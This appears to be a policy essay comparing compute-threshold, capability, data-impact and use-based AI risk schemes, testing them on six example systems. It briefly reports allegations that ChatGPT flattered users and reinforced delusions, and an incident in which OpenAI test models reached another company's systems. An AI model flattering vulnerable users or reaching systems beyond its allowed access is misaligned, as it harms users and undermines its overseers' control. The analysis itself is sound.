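Llama 3.1 405B: 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

DeepSeek-V3: 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

Only Llama 3.1 405B, from Meta, is above the EU's line. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters in total, but it is a "mixture of experts", which means that it uses only part of its network, about 37 billion parameters, for each token. The compute estimate should therefore count only those 37 billion. Using the total instead would give 6.0 × 10^25 operations, well above the line.

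The rule leaves out some operations, such as those that grow with the length of the text. For Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compare it with a more detailed calculation that gives 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%. A second method starts from the hardware:

C = number of chips × peak speed × training time × share of peak speed achieved

Meta trained the model on 16,384 chips with a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second each. At 40% of that speed, the chips would have needed about 67 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is plausible because large training runs usually take two to four months. For 23 models with enough published information, the two methods' estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. Erben and colleagues propose that developers report both estimates and use their geometric mean.

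Deciding which computation to count is harder than the arithmetic. According to Recital 111 of the AI Act, the total includes all activities meant to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. Heim and Koessler wanted to count only pre-training, the main training run, because fine-tuning usually added about 1% and many companies fine-tune the same model repeatedly. The 1% figure soon became outdated. By one estimate, DeepSeek spent about 20% of the compute for its R1 reasoning model on training after the main run. In the 2025 report, which Heim co-wrote, the default is to count all computation that directly changes the final model's parameters, though developers need not itemise operations that together make up less than 20% of the total.

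An authority can easily check a compute figure only if the developer cooperates. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of possible checks, finds that the EU and US rules rely on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical means of confirming them. Cloud companies already record which chips customers rent and for how long. These records would help check compute used on rented hardware, but not in a developer's own data centre. Chips that securely count their own operations would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop, and about four more years to become common.

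### From presumption to designation in the EU

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A provider or the Commission could test whether a model has these capabilities, but the Act presumes that it does if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations.

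Article 52 then requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that the model will cross it. Because companies plan large training runs carefully, Erben and colleagues think a developer typically knows one to three weeks before the main run begins that the model will cross the threshold. The Commission could therefore receive the notice before training starts. It can learn little about risk from an untrained model, so Erben and colleagues recommend further reports when training ends and when the model is final.

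The provider can try to rebut the presumption when it sends the notification. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the provider can argue that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, or that it has them but still poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

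The Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII lists the criteria, which include compute, test results, training data, business users, the number of parameters, the number of registered end users, and the kinds of input and output the model handles. A provider can ask for a reassessment six months after designation if it has new reasons.

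These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, as Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. The official text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, consolidated on 27 July 2026, still sets it at 10^25. It is less clear whether the Commission has designated any model. Unofficial websites contradict each other, and better evidence would be a published decision or the list of systemic-risk models that the Act requires the Commission to publish.

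### The 10^26 threshold in the United States

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, was the first major US rule to use a compute threshold for AI models. It set the general threshold at 10^26 operations, with a lower one for models trained mainly on biological sequences. It also covered the owners of very large computing clusters, defined partly by a theoretical speed of 10^20 operations per second. Such a cluster could reach 10^26 operations in about twelve days at full speed, so the two thresholds were reasonably well matched.

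President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. xAI's Grok-3, the first model that the research institute Epoch AI estimates to have crossed 10^26, came out the following month. So no model known to be above the threshold was released while the order was in force, although developers also had to report planned training.

Two states have since adopted the same number:

| Rule | Status | What it requires above 10^26 |
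|---|---|---|
| Order 14110 | Revoked in January 2025 | Tell the government about training plans, the security of the weights and the results of safety tests |
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Publish and follow a safety framework, and report safety incidents within 72 hours |

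California also requires a published safety framework, but only from developers with high revenue, and New York has a similar revenue test. California's compute count includes the original training run, fine-tuning and other significant later changes.

Neither state gives developers a procedure like the EU's for arguing that a model above the threshold is harmless, and neither lets officials designate a dangerous model below it. This makes the laws more predictable, since a developer can work out its position from the 6ND rule and its accounts. But if the threshold is wrong, legislators have to amend the law. California has partly planned for this by requiring its technology department to recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027.

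### How many models are over the lines

Epoch AI lists 33 publicly known models with an estimated training compute of at least 10^25. It lists another 22 that are probably below that threshold but might be above it. The newest models on the list date from mid-2025, so the true number must now be higher.

Epoch labels nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and ten as speculative. It gives no figure for most of the speculative ones. Depending on how strictly one counts, the total could range from nine models to 55, which may help explain why second-hand reports in spring 2026 gave totals from 12 to more than 30.

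When a developer publishes too little for a direct calculation, Epoch often estimates compute from the model's test scores. It checked this method on models with known compute and found that the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Training Qwen2.5 72B, one of those models, took 7.9 × 10^24 operations, which is below the EU's threshold, but the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, which is above it. These estimates also can't be used as evidence that compute predicts performance, because they are inferred from performance.

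Only two models on the same list, Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, have estimates above 10^26. Grok-3's estimate is 4.6 × 10^26. Claude Opus 4's is 1.5 × 10^26, but it is speculative and its range extends below 10^26. Epoch's undated summary of its findings adds a third known model, Grok 4, as the largest known training run at about 5 × 10^26, but leading developers now rarely publish these figures.

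Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 in its central scenario, compared with 10 in its slower scenario and 80 in its faster one. The central projection for 2030 is more than 200. For the EU's lower threshold, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models by the end of 2028. Some of those models may be available only in China and so fall outside EU law. But Epoch counts training runs, so it treats DeepSeek-V3 and R1, which DeepSeek built from V3, as one model. A regulator might count them as two, depending on its rule for modified models.

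### What a compute threshold misses

DeepSeek-V3 is the best-known example of a model that the EU's compute threshold misses, at least if the aim is to catch models of a given ability. It performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o on many common tests. Epoch roughly estimates that training GPT-4o took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, about 12 times as many as the 6ND rule gives for DeepSeek-V3. GPT-4o therefore falls above the threshold and DeepSeek-V3 below it, despite their similar ability.

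Some of this was predictable, because developers keep finding ways to train a model of a given ability with less compute. Epoch estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train. If efficiency triples every year, as Anthropic assumes in its description of normal progress, an equally capable model would take about 2.3 × 10^24 two years later, which is less than DeepSeek used. This can happen without anyone evading the rule, and every developer that keeps up with the field benefits.

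Improvements after the main training run can have a similar effect. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that these improvements can raise a model's performance by as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. At the upper end, a model trained with 10^24 operations could perform like one trained with 2 × 10^25. Using more computation while a model is running can improve its answers further.

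Distillation makes the count itself ambiguous. In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". Suppose a company trains a student with 30 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens, and Llama 3.1 405B acts as the teacher on every token. The student's own training takes:

6 × (30 × 10^9) × (5 × 10^12) = 9.0 × 10^23

The teacher only makes predictions and doesn't learn, so it needs about two operations per parameter per token:

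2 × (405 × 10^9) × (5 × 10^12) ≈ 4.1 × 10^24

Under the approach that Erben and colleagues recommend, the company would add these figures and report about 5.0 × 10^24 operations, half the EU threshold. It would not include the 3.8 × 10^25 operations that Meta used to train the teacher. Including them would bring the total to about 4.3 × 10^25 and put the student above the threshold.

There is a reasonable case for leaving out the teacher's training compute. A student doesn't inherit all of its teacher's abilities, and if every student's total included its teacher's compute, even a tiny model could count as one of the most advanced in the world. Erben and colleagues also doubt that anyone can measure how much of a student's ability comes from its teacher. But a figure that excludes the teacher can seriously understate what the student can do. New York's legislators tried to deal with this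 in the bill they passed in June 2025, before the governor negotiated changes. That version would have covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million, whatever the student's own compute.

Compute thresholds can also miss small specialist models. Evo 2, the model trained on DNA, has 40 billion parameters and learned from about 9.3 trillion tokens, which gives roughly 2.2 × 10^24 operations. Epoch looked for biology models above 10^25 operations and found none. Lowering the EU threshold wouldn't necessarily help, because this part of the Act applies only to general-purpose models. Heim and Koessler accept that a compute threshold will miss dangerous specialist models, and they leave those models to other rules.

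Even language models can gain a narrow skill with little additional compute. Erben and colleagues describe a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose score on a test of school mathematics rose from 45% to 68% after further training that used about 2% of the original compute. Models of that size still seem to lack the broad reasoning ability of larger ones, but that is less reassuring when the risk comes from a single dangerous skill.

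### Older and ordinary models above the line

A fixed threshold also produces more false alarms over time. When EU negotiators agreed on 10^25 in December 2023, GPT-4's training compute was about twice the threshold, and few other models exceeded it. The largest known training run, Grok 4's, used 50 times the threshold. GPT-4 would still exceed it, although its abilities are now ordinary. Epoch's list also includes Inflection-2, a 2023 model that has long since stopped being a leading one, and a model from the Saudi oil company Aramco, at an estimated 1.1 × 10^25.

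The Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, so a model can stop having them without changing, but its training compute never falls. The provider of an old model above the compute threshold should therefore have a good chance of rebutting the presumption. The provider would still have to prepare the argument, and the Commission would have to read it, for a model that neither considers dangerous.

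A large training run may also produce a disappointing model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but that evaluators did not find it much better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some people in the industry suspect that xAI lacked training techniques that its competitors had. Grok 4 was still among the leading models and worth examining, so a regulator that flagged it for its training compute would not necessarily have raised a false alarm. But the case shows that differences in compute among leading models are a poor guide to which is the most capable.

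### Hooker's criticism and the case for a first filter

The best-known criticism of these rules is *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, which the computer scientist Sara Hooker published in July 2024. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so thresholds like those in the EU and US were likely to fail. One of her examples was Falcon 180B, which much smaller models, including Llama 3 8B, outperformed within a year. By the 6ND rule, Falcon took about 3.8 × 10^24 operations to train and Llama 3 8B about 7.2 × 10^23, so the better model used less than a fifth of the compute. If lawmakers did use thresholds, she wanted the thresholds to change with the field and to combine compute with other measures of risk.

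Hooker then led the research lab of Cohere, a company that builds language models. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a guide for policymakers, cites her paper and warns about the same limits. But it acknowledges that outsiders can verify compute and that the measure works for very different systems, which are the main reasons regulators like it.

Heim and Koessler replied a month later that Hooker had paid too little attention to what the thresholds are for. They agreed that compute is a crude proxy and therefore generally shouldn't be used to determine which safeguards a model needs. They recommended using compute to identify models that deserve a closer look, then testing those models to determine which safeguards they need.

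This answers part of Hooker's criticism. A first filter can tolerate false alarms, because the next stage can remove them with some extra paperwork. Misses are more serious, because nobody tests a model that the filter has let through. The argument for using compute as a first filter therefore depends on officials being able to designate smaller models, as they can in the EU. It is weaker in California and New York, where they cannot.

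The models released since 2024 support Hooker's claim that a fixed threshold quickly goes out of date. DeepSeek-V3 appeared within six months of her paper, and Grok 4 showed that a much larger training run doesn't necessarily produce a much better model. But they don't show that compute has become useless. On Epoch's list, most of the leading models of mid-2025 were above the 10^25 threshold, including those from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. A regulator who used the threshold only to decide whom to contact first would have contacted most of the right companies, though DeepSeek would have been the most important omission.

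### Whether to raise the EU threshold

The two sides now largely agree that the EU's compute threshold needs regular revision, but not on whether to raise or lower it. One reason to lower it is that training is becoming more efficient, so a given ability takes less compute each year. Limited staff at the regulator and society's growing experience with older models are reasons to raise it.

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26. They think it should identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models and that 10^25 catches too many older ones. The Commission could still designate important models below the new threshold. But DeepSeek-V3 is already below 10^25 by a factor of three and would be below 10^26 by a factor of 30. With the higher threshold, the Commission would have to find many more such models by itself.

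A higher threshold also wouldn't work for long. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models grows about fivefold a year. At that rate, a tenfold increase in the threshold would offset about 17 months of growth. Epoch's central projection is that 30 models will be above 10^26 by the start of 2027, which is already more than Erben and colleagues want the threshold to cover.

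They therefore also suggest reviewing the threshold twice a year, or tying it to the largest known training run, for example at a tenth of its size. With Grok 4 as the reference, the threshold would now be about 5 × 10^25. It would have excluded GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B while keeping Grok-3 and GPT-4.5. A moving threshold would keep up with the field, but developers could not be sure in advance where it would be, because a competitor's training run might move it. It would also depend on the largest developers disclosing their compute, which they increasingly don't do.

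Political pressure has mostly been for a higher threshold. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted to raise it to reduce the burden on local companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, also supported a revision. In February 2026, the Commission's internal plans made reviewing the threshold a priority for the year but lowered the priority of work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that by April the Commission had still not committed to a change.

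That order of priorities has a drawback, because a higher threshold would make the EU rely more on the other criteria. Researchers have already proposed ways to apply them. One study in the Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* combines results from varied tests into a general measure of capability, which could identify a model like DeepSeek-V3 even if its developer used little compute. The Joint Research Centre's *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* proposes a way to measure how widely people use a model, since a biased model can do large-scale harm simply because many people use it.

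## Six systems put through every scheme, and what each scheme misses

The disputes about lists and thresholds stem from a disagreement about where the risk lies. If it lies in the data, regulators should worry most about systems that hold sensitive records. If it lies in the use, they should look at the decisions people make with a system, and if it lies in the model, at what the model could do regardless of who uses it. One way to test these views is to put the same six systems through every scheme.

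Federal impact levels bind only US agencies and the contractors that run systems for them, so the table shows the rating an agency would probably assign if it ran the system itself. The EU column shows how the system would be classified if someone offered or used it in the EU. The capability column covers developers' own frameworks and the EU code of practice. The compute column covers the EU threshold of 10^25 operations and the California and New York threshold of 10^26.

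| System | Federal impact level | EU high-risk rules | Capability thresholds | Compute thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud scorer for welfare claims | Moderate | High-risk | Not crossed | Not crossed |
| CV ranker built on a small model | Moderate | High-risk | Not crossed | Not crossed |
| General chatbot used as a companion | Moderate | Companionship is not a listed use | Often crossed, for other dangers | Often crossed |
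| Coding agent on a frontier model, with public data only | Low | Not high-risk | Usually crossed | Usually crossed |
| Small biological design model | Low | Not high-risk | Unknown, because nobody has to test it | Not crossed |
| Frontier model used only by its developer | High, if its weights count as information | Not high-risk when used for AI research | Usually crossed | Usually crossed |

Six hand-picked systems can show that a gap exists, but not how many real products fall into it.

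### The Dutch fraud scorer

The Dutch tax authority's fraud scorer is the best documented of the six, because several bodies investigated it after the childcare benefits scandal. The authority introduced it in 2013. Its self-learning algorithm used dozens of indicators to estimate how likely a childcare benefit application was to contain mistakes. As Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes, the authority approved low-scoring applications automatically and sent high-scoring ones to civil servants, who could not see what had produced the score. It immediately suspended payments to families whose applications scored high.

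One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The tax authority used it from at least March 2016 until October 2018, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), the Dutch privacy regulator's decision to fine the finance minister. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights later analysed all the applications from 2014 and 2018 and found that parents of foreign descent were up to twice as likely as parents of Dutch descent to face checks, as NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022) reported. Households with incomes below €20,000 also accounted for 82.3% of the 1,000 highest scores, according to DutchReview's *Dutch tax authorities specifically targeted low-income individuals for fraud*, although this is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all applicants earned that little.

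The EU's high-risk rules clearly cover this system, because Annex III lists systems that public authorities use to decide whether to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits. The provider could not use the exemption for minor tasks, because the privacy regulator found that the scoring was profiling under the GDPR, and the AI Act uses the same definition. The capability and compute thresholds don't apply to such a simple model.

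An agency using the federal ratings would probably call the scorer moderate-impact, since it holds identity, income and entitlement information. The agency would then have to protect those files from theft and tampering. But the Dutch parents lost their benefits because the system worked as intended and officials acted on its scores, not because anyone stole or tampered with their files.

The scorer did fall under a different kind of data rule, the GDPR, which doesn't require a security failure. The privacy regulator used it to impose fines totalling €2.75 million for three unlawful uses of nationality data, including the scorer's indicator. But the regulator had received its first tip in April 2017 and didn't issue the fines until November 2021, ten months after the government resigned over the affair.

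High-risk status would have addressed some of what went wrong. The tax authority didn't assess the risk to human rights before it used the scorer, according to Amnesty International, and its staff had no explanation of the scores they relied on. The Act's duties on risk management and human oversight cover both failings. But classifying AI more carefully would not have removed the harsh repayment rules that staff applied next, or the tax office's list of suspected fraudsters, because neither was AI. If a parent labelled a fraudster had to repay more than €3,000, the authority assumed deliberate intent or gross negligence and refused to let them pay in instalments. A missing signature could cost a family all the benefits it had received. The list was secret and held 270,000 people, based on risk factors that included a second nationality and donations to mosques, DutchNews (2022) reported.

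The Act would also be slow to help, because providers of scorers that public authorities already use generally have until August 2030 to comply.

### A CV ranker built on a small model

Suppose a company builds its CV ranker on a language model with 3 billion parameters, trained on 2 trillion tokens. The 6ND rule gives:

6 × (3 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 3.6 × 10^22

This is about 1/280 of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. It is also below 10^23 operations. According to a guide from SAIG, the Commission presumes that a model above that level is general-purpose if it can also generate language, audio, images or video. The company would therefore probably have no duties for the model itself. It would still have all the high-risk duties for the product, because the ranker evaluates and profiles job applicants.

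NIST assumes a moderate rating for résumé screening. That rating protects applicants if someone steals their CVs but, as with the fraud scorer, doesn't help a qualified applicant whom the software ranks last.

A capability test would be misleading for a CV ranker. Capability thresholds put weaker models in lower tiers, but a ranker often harms applicants because of what it can't do. It might fail to recognise a foreign degree, or treat a year spent caring for a parent as a sign of unreliability. A stronger model might read both CVs correctly, but it might also be better at guessing an applicant's ethnicity from a hobby or a school, so greater ability doesn't guarantee fairness. A model's ability to write malware is irrelevant to any of these harms.

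None of the four schemes considers how many employers use the same ranker. An applicant may miss out on one job if a single employer uses a bad ranker, but may be unable to find work in a trade if most employers in it use that ranker. The EU can consider a model's reach when deciding whether it poses systemic risk, but only for general-purpose models.

### A general chatbot used as a companion

People also use general chatbots for company and advice, and several US states allege that this has done serious harm. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their state courts, alleging that it designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging so that users would trust it. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they also allege that the chatbot reinforced users' delusions,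 gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged some users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. OpenAI replied that it had built age-specific protections that many other products lack, such as parental controls and break reminders, and that no system can be perfect.

The states still have to prove these allegations. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) points out that the states share the same lawyers and that their complaints contain large identical passages, so the eight suits are not independent assessments. But other states have made similar claims. Kentucky sued the chatbot company Character.AI in January, and *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) describes the case as the first of its kind by a state. In June Florida sued OpenAI over what it called a tool that "feigns human compassion"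 (EPIC, *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). California sued OpenAI in November, accusing it of deceptive safety claims (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026).

Annex III doesn't list companionship. In *General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act*, the blogger abeldantas, who sits on the Act's Advisory Forum, explains the list as cases in which someone uses a system to judge a person, for example for a job, a loan or a benefit. This explanation fits most entries, though not all. It doesn't fit a companion chatbot, which doesn't judge its user for anybody.

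Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a general chatbot could still be high-risk if its provider presented it as suitable for everything. But a provider that convincingly ruled out all the listed uses would avoid that status without having to change how the chatbot talks to lonely teenagers.

Other parts of the Act come closer to the alleged harm. Providers must ensure users know they are talking to a machine, though users can know this and still become dependent. The Act also bans manipulative techniques, and the exploitation of vulnerabilities such as age, when they distort people's behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. An authority would have to show this for a particular product, so in practice the ban would work more like a lawsuit than a classification. A voice companion might also be high-risk because emotion recognition is a listed use, which the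 Act defines as inferring emotions from biometric data. That can include a voice but not typed text.

A federal agency running the chatbot would probably rate it moderate because people confide details about their health and families. That rating would help keep the conversations private, but the states are complaining about the chatbot's replies to these users.

A chatbot built on a leading model may well cross capability and compute thresholds, but its developer would then add safeguards against weapons or cyberattacks. The category closest to the alleged harms is harmful manipulation, which the EU code and Google DeepMind's framework both include. Under the Act, a systemic risk has to be large-scale. A developer could argue that separate injuries to individual users don't qualify, while a regulator could answer that a chatbot with very many users can cause many such injuries. The alleged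 harms also don't require a frontier model, because a much weaker chatbot could flatter a user and agree with a delusion.

The states therefore relied on laws with no risk tiers. According to Zweifel-Keegan in *A view from DC*, their core allegation is that OpenAI broke laws on unfair and deceptive trade practices by marketing ChatGPT as safe. Whether such laws apply depends largely on what a company tells the public, so they can cover harms that no legislator listed in advance. But a state usually sues only after people have been hurt, and a company that had promised less about safety would be harder to sue for deception.

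### A coding agent that uses only public data

Suppose a company gives a frontier model a command line and network access so it can repair open-source software. The agent reads public code and documentation and has no access to personal data or trade secrets.

An agency would probably rate this agent low-impact. The information it reads is public, and altering it would do the agency little harm. The agent's passwords and access keys wouldn't raise the rating, because NIST ties their protection to that of the user information on the system. FIPS 199's definition of impact also doesn't mention damage to another organisation's network, which is the main harm this agent could cause.

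NIST's baselines include least-privilege limits on access for moderate- and high-impact systems but not for low-impact ones. Because this system is rated low, an agency that followed the procedure without tailoring it would omit the control that matters most for an agent with network access.

The EU's high-risk rules don't apply either, because Annex III doesn't list software development. The agent's classification wouldn't change if a criminal used it to attack a hospital.

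Capability thresholds address this danger most directly. If the company built the agent on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's Critical rating for cyberattacks would require safeguards and monitoring. If it used an Anthropic model, cyber tiers would apply only under Anthropic's EU compliance document. The underlying model would probably also exceed the EU's compute threshold, which would give the Commission a reason to test it.

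Both of these schemes rate the model, so they give the same result for the agent and for a version that can only suggest code in a text box. But only the agent could carry out an attack without a person.

### A small biological design model

Suppose a university laboratory trains a model with 1 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens of public genetic sequences, to help design useful proteins. Training takes:

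6 × (1 × 10^9) × (1 × 10^12) = 6 × 10^21

This is less than a thousandth of the EU threshold. President Biden's revoked order set a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. That threshold would have covered Evo 2 but not this smaller model.

Even a biological model trained with more than 10^25 operations might also fall outside the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, because genetic sequences are not among the outputs in the Commission's test for such models, though that test is only indicative.

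Annex III doesn't list biological design. Article 2(6) also exempts systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, so the laboratory may be outside the Act. The federal ratings also miss the risk, because the sequences are public and don't need to be kept confidential.

A capability threshold would rightly focus on whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote their frameworks for their own models, and the EU code is for providers of general-purpose models. A university has no duty to run the tests and may lack people who know how. The existing tests also consist mostly of questions for language models, which a model that produces only sequences can't answer.

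How much danger this model poses is uncertain. Researchers mostly use such models for medicine and basic biology, and turning a harmful design into a weapon is still difficult, for the practical reasons that the laboratory trial with novices illustrated. The schemes are right to leave the model alone if it is harmless, but they would also leave it alone if it were dangerous, because none of them includes a step that leads anyone to examine it.

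### A frontier model used only inside its developer

Developers use their best models before anyone else does. GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release. METR estimated in spring 2026 that leading companies' internal models were, on average, about two months ahead of their public ones.

An internal model can be more dangerous than the version customers later receive. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain that employees often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. These models may be able to change the company's code, call on other AI systems and start training runs. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, writes that OpenAI models under test reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face, in July 2026, and that a research model OpenAI used only internally had the broadest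 confirmed role in the incident.

The high-risk rules do little before release. Annex III doesn't list AI research, though an internal model would be high-risk if the company used it to decide which employees to promote. The federal scheme could unexpectedly give the highest rating of all, if an agency ran the model and counted its weights as information whose theft could lead to deaths. But the scheme doesn't bind the developer, which is a private company, and a high rating would protect the weights from theft without limiting what the model may do.

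Capability frameworks cover internal models, at least in part. For a model rated Critical, OpenAI requires safeguards during development as well as before release. A compute threshold can take effect even before training starts.

California and New York use this advantage, though New York's law takes effect only in January 2027. Both define deployment as making a model available to a third party, so a developer publishes its report on a new model only when it releases the model. But they also require large developers to explain how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use, and to send the authorities a confidential summary of those assessments every quarter. Developers must review the assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but Kwon and Casper point out that neither law defines that word. A federal bill from September 2025 has a larger gap. It would ban noncompliant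 developers from deploying models, but it counts a model as deployed only when it leaves the developer's custody, so the ban would never affect a purely internal model.

### Whether the EU Act covers unreleased models

The AI Act doesn't say clearly whether it covers internal use. Article 2 applies to providers that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. For general-purpose models, it mentions only placing them on the market, which suggests that a model no outsider can use is exempt. The definition of a general-purpose model supports this reading, because it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

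Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, examines the arguments on both sides and thinks that many internal models could still be covered, because of the systems that contain them. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. Under Article 3(11), a provider can put a system into service by supplying it for its "own use" in the EU.
2. A developer that gives its staff a model with an interface, tools and access to company code has built a system, and puts it into service when they start work with it.
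3. Recital 97 states that when a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model should count as placed on the market.
4. The duties for general-purpose models therefore apply, even though the developer has sold nothing.

Kwon and Casper interpret the Act in much the same way. The argument is persuasive because a bare model is of little use to a company's staff, so almost any serious internal use involves a system. Its weakest step is the third, because a recital helps courts interpret a law but can't create a duty that the articles don't support.

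Recital 97 also says the duties should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. This exception would cover a model that tidies up meeting notes, but probably not one that writes most of the code for a company's commercial products. The Commission seems to accept at least that the duties can apply to essential internal uses, since its guidelines give such use as an example of placing a model on the market, according to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*.

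A developer might instead claim the exemption for scientific research, arguing that a model running AI experiments is doing science. Kwon and Casper reply that speeding up a commercial model's development is product research, which the exemption doesn't cover. The developer's argument has some basis, because the same experiment can advance both science and a product, but the exemption requires science to be the sole purpose.

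Testing is harder to bring within the Act. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market or into service. Pistillo therefore concludes that the Act probably doesn't cover work before internal deployment, including tests in which a model does damage. If the provider later releases the model, it has to show that it also managed systemic risks during development. That duty may never arise if the provider neither releases the model nor deploys it internally.

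The Act's territorial reach is also unclear. A company based in California could keep an internal model away from its European staff, but the Act might still apply if those staff used the model's output, such as research results produced with it by colleagues in California. No court has settled any of this, and Pistillo treats the whole issue as open.

Even a favourable ruling would not make internal models easy to supervise. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models before release, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Restricting market access has no effect on a model that isn't on the market. The unit responsible had 36 staff shortly before the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

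Kwon and Casper describe a more basic difficulty. To decide whether the law covers a model, an authority needs to know the model's compute, abilities and uses, but it often can't demand that information until it has shown that the model is covered. Customers, journalists and researchers supply some of the missing facts about a product on sale, but nobody outside the company can do this for an internal model. In the EU, providers don't have to submit the detailed report on a model until they place it on the market, and before then the authorities may see little more than a general description of the company's safety procedures.

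### Where the risk lies

One way to locate a system's risk is to find the single change that would remove most of the danger. The Dutch scorer's risk came from its use. It would have stopped harming parents if the tax authority had used it to sort incoming post instead, whereas replacing it with a more capable model could have left them just as badly off. The coding agent's risk comes from both its model's ability and the system's permissions, so it would be much safer if either the model couldn't break into networks or the company disconnected the agent from them.

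The companion chatbot doesn't fit any of the three views. If the states are right, the most useful changes would be to make it less eager to please and to protect children who use it. These changes concern the product's design and audience, and none of the four schemes uses either as its main trigger, though the EU's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities takes both into account.

So the risk can come from a system's data, use or capabilities, and a scheme based on only one of these will miss some risky systems however well officials apply it. Supporters of each scheme have a reply to this.

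Data-based schemes miss harm from systems that work as designed, such as the fraud scorer and the CV ranker. Their supporters can reply that NIST wrote its standard to protect information and never presented it as a test of fairness. A US agency that ran the Dutch scorer would probably also have to treat it as high-impact AI under the White House memorandum, and therefore test it and let people appeal. That is a good answer as long as nobody treats a low security rating as proof that a system is safe in other ways.

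Use-based schemes miss uses that nobody listed, deliberate misuse, and harm that occurs before anyone deploys a system for a listed purpose. Their supporters reply that legislators can extend the list and that criminal law deals with deliberate misuse. In the EU, though, extending the list is harder than they suggest, because the Commission can add uses only within the eight existing areas of Annex III. Companionship doesn't obviously belong to any of them, so legislators would probably have to amend the Act to cover it.

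Supporters of use-based rules also point to the Act's separate duties for powerful models. Large AI companies argue that the draft high-risk guidelines would undermine that separation by making almost every general-purpose model high-risk. In reply, abeldantas argues that a provider can avoid high-risk status by genuinely excluding the listed uses, since companies already train their models to refuse dangerous requests. The EU should therefore apply both sets of rules in parallel, one based on a system's use and the other on its model's capability. Training a model to refuse is imperfect, as the results on jailbreaks show, but the draft requires a real attempt to exclude a use, not a guarantee that nobody will get round it.

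Capability schemes miss weak systems in powerful roles. Supporters never meant these schemes to replace discrimination law, and can fairly say that a test for weapons-related abilities has no bearing on a benefits office. They argue for acting early because some harms are too large to wait for, but weak systems can also contribute to large-scale harm. By mid-2021, 42,000 parents had come forward as victims of the Dutch benefits system, according to Amnesty International, although the risk-scoring system was only one of the causes.

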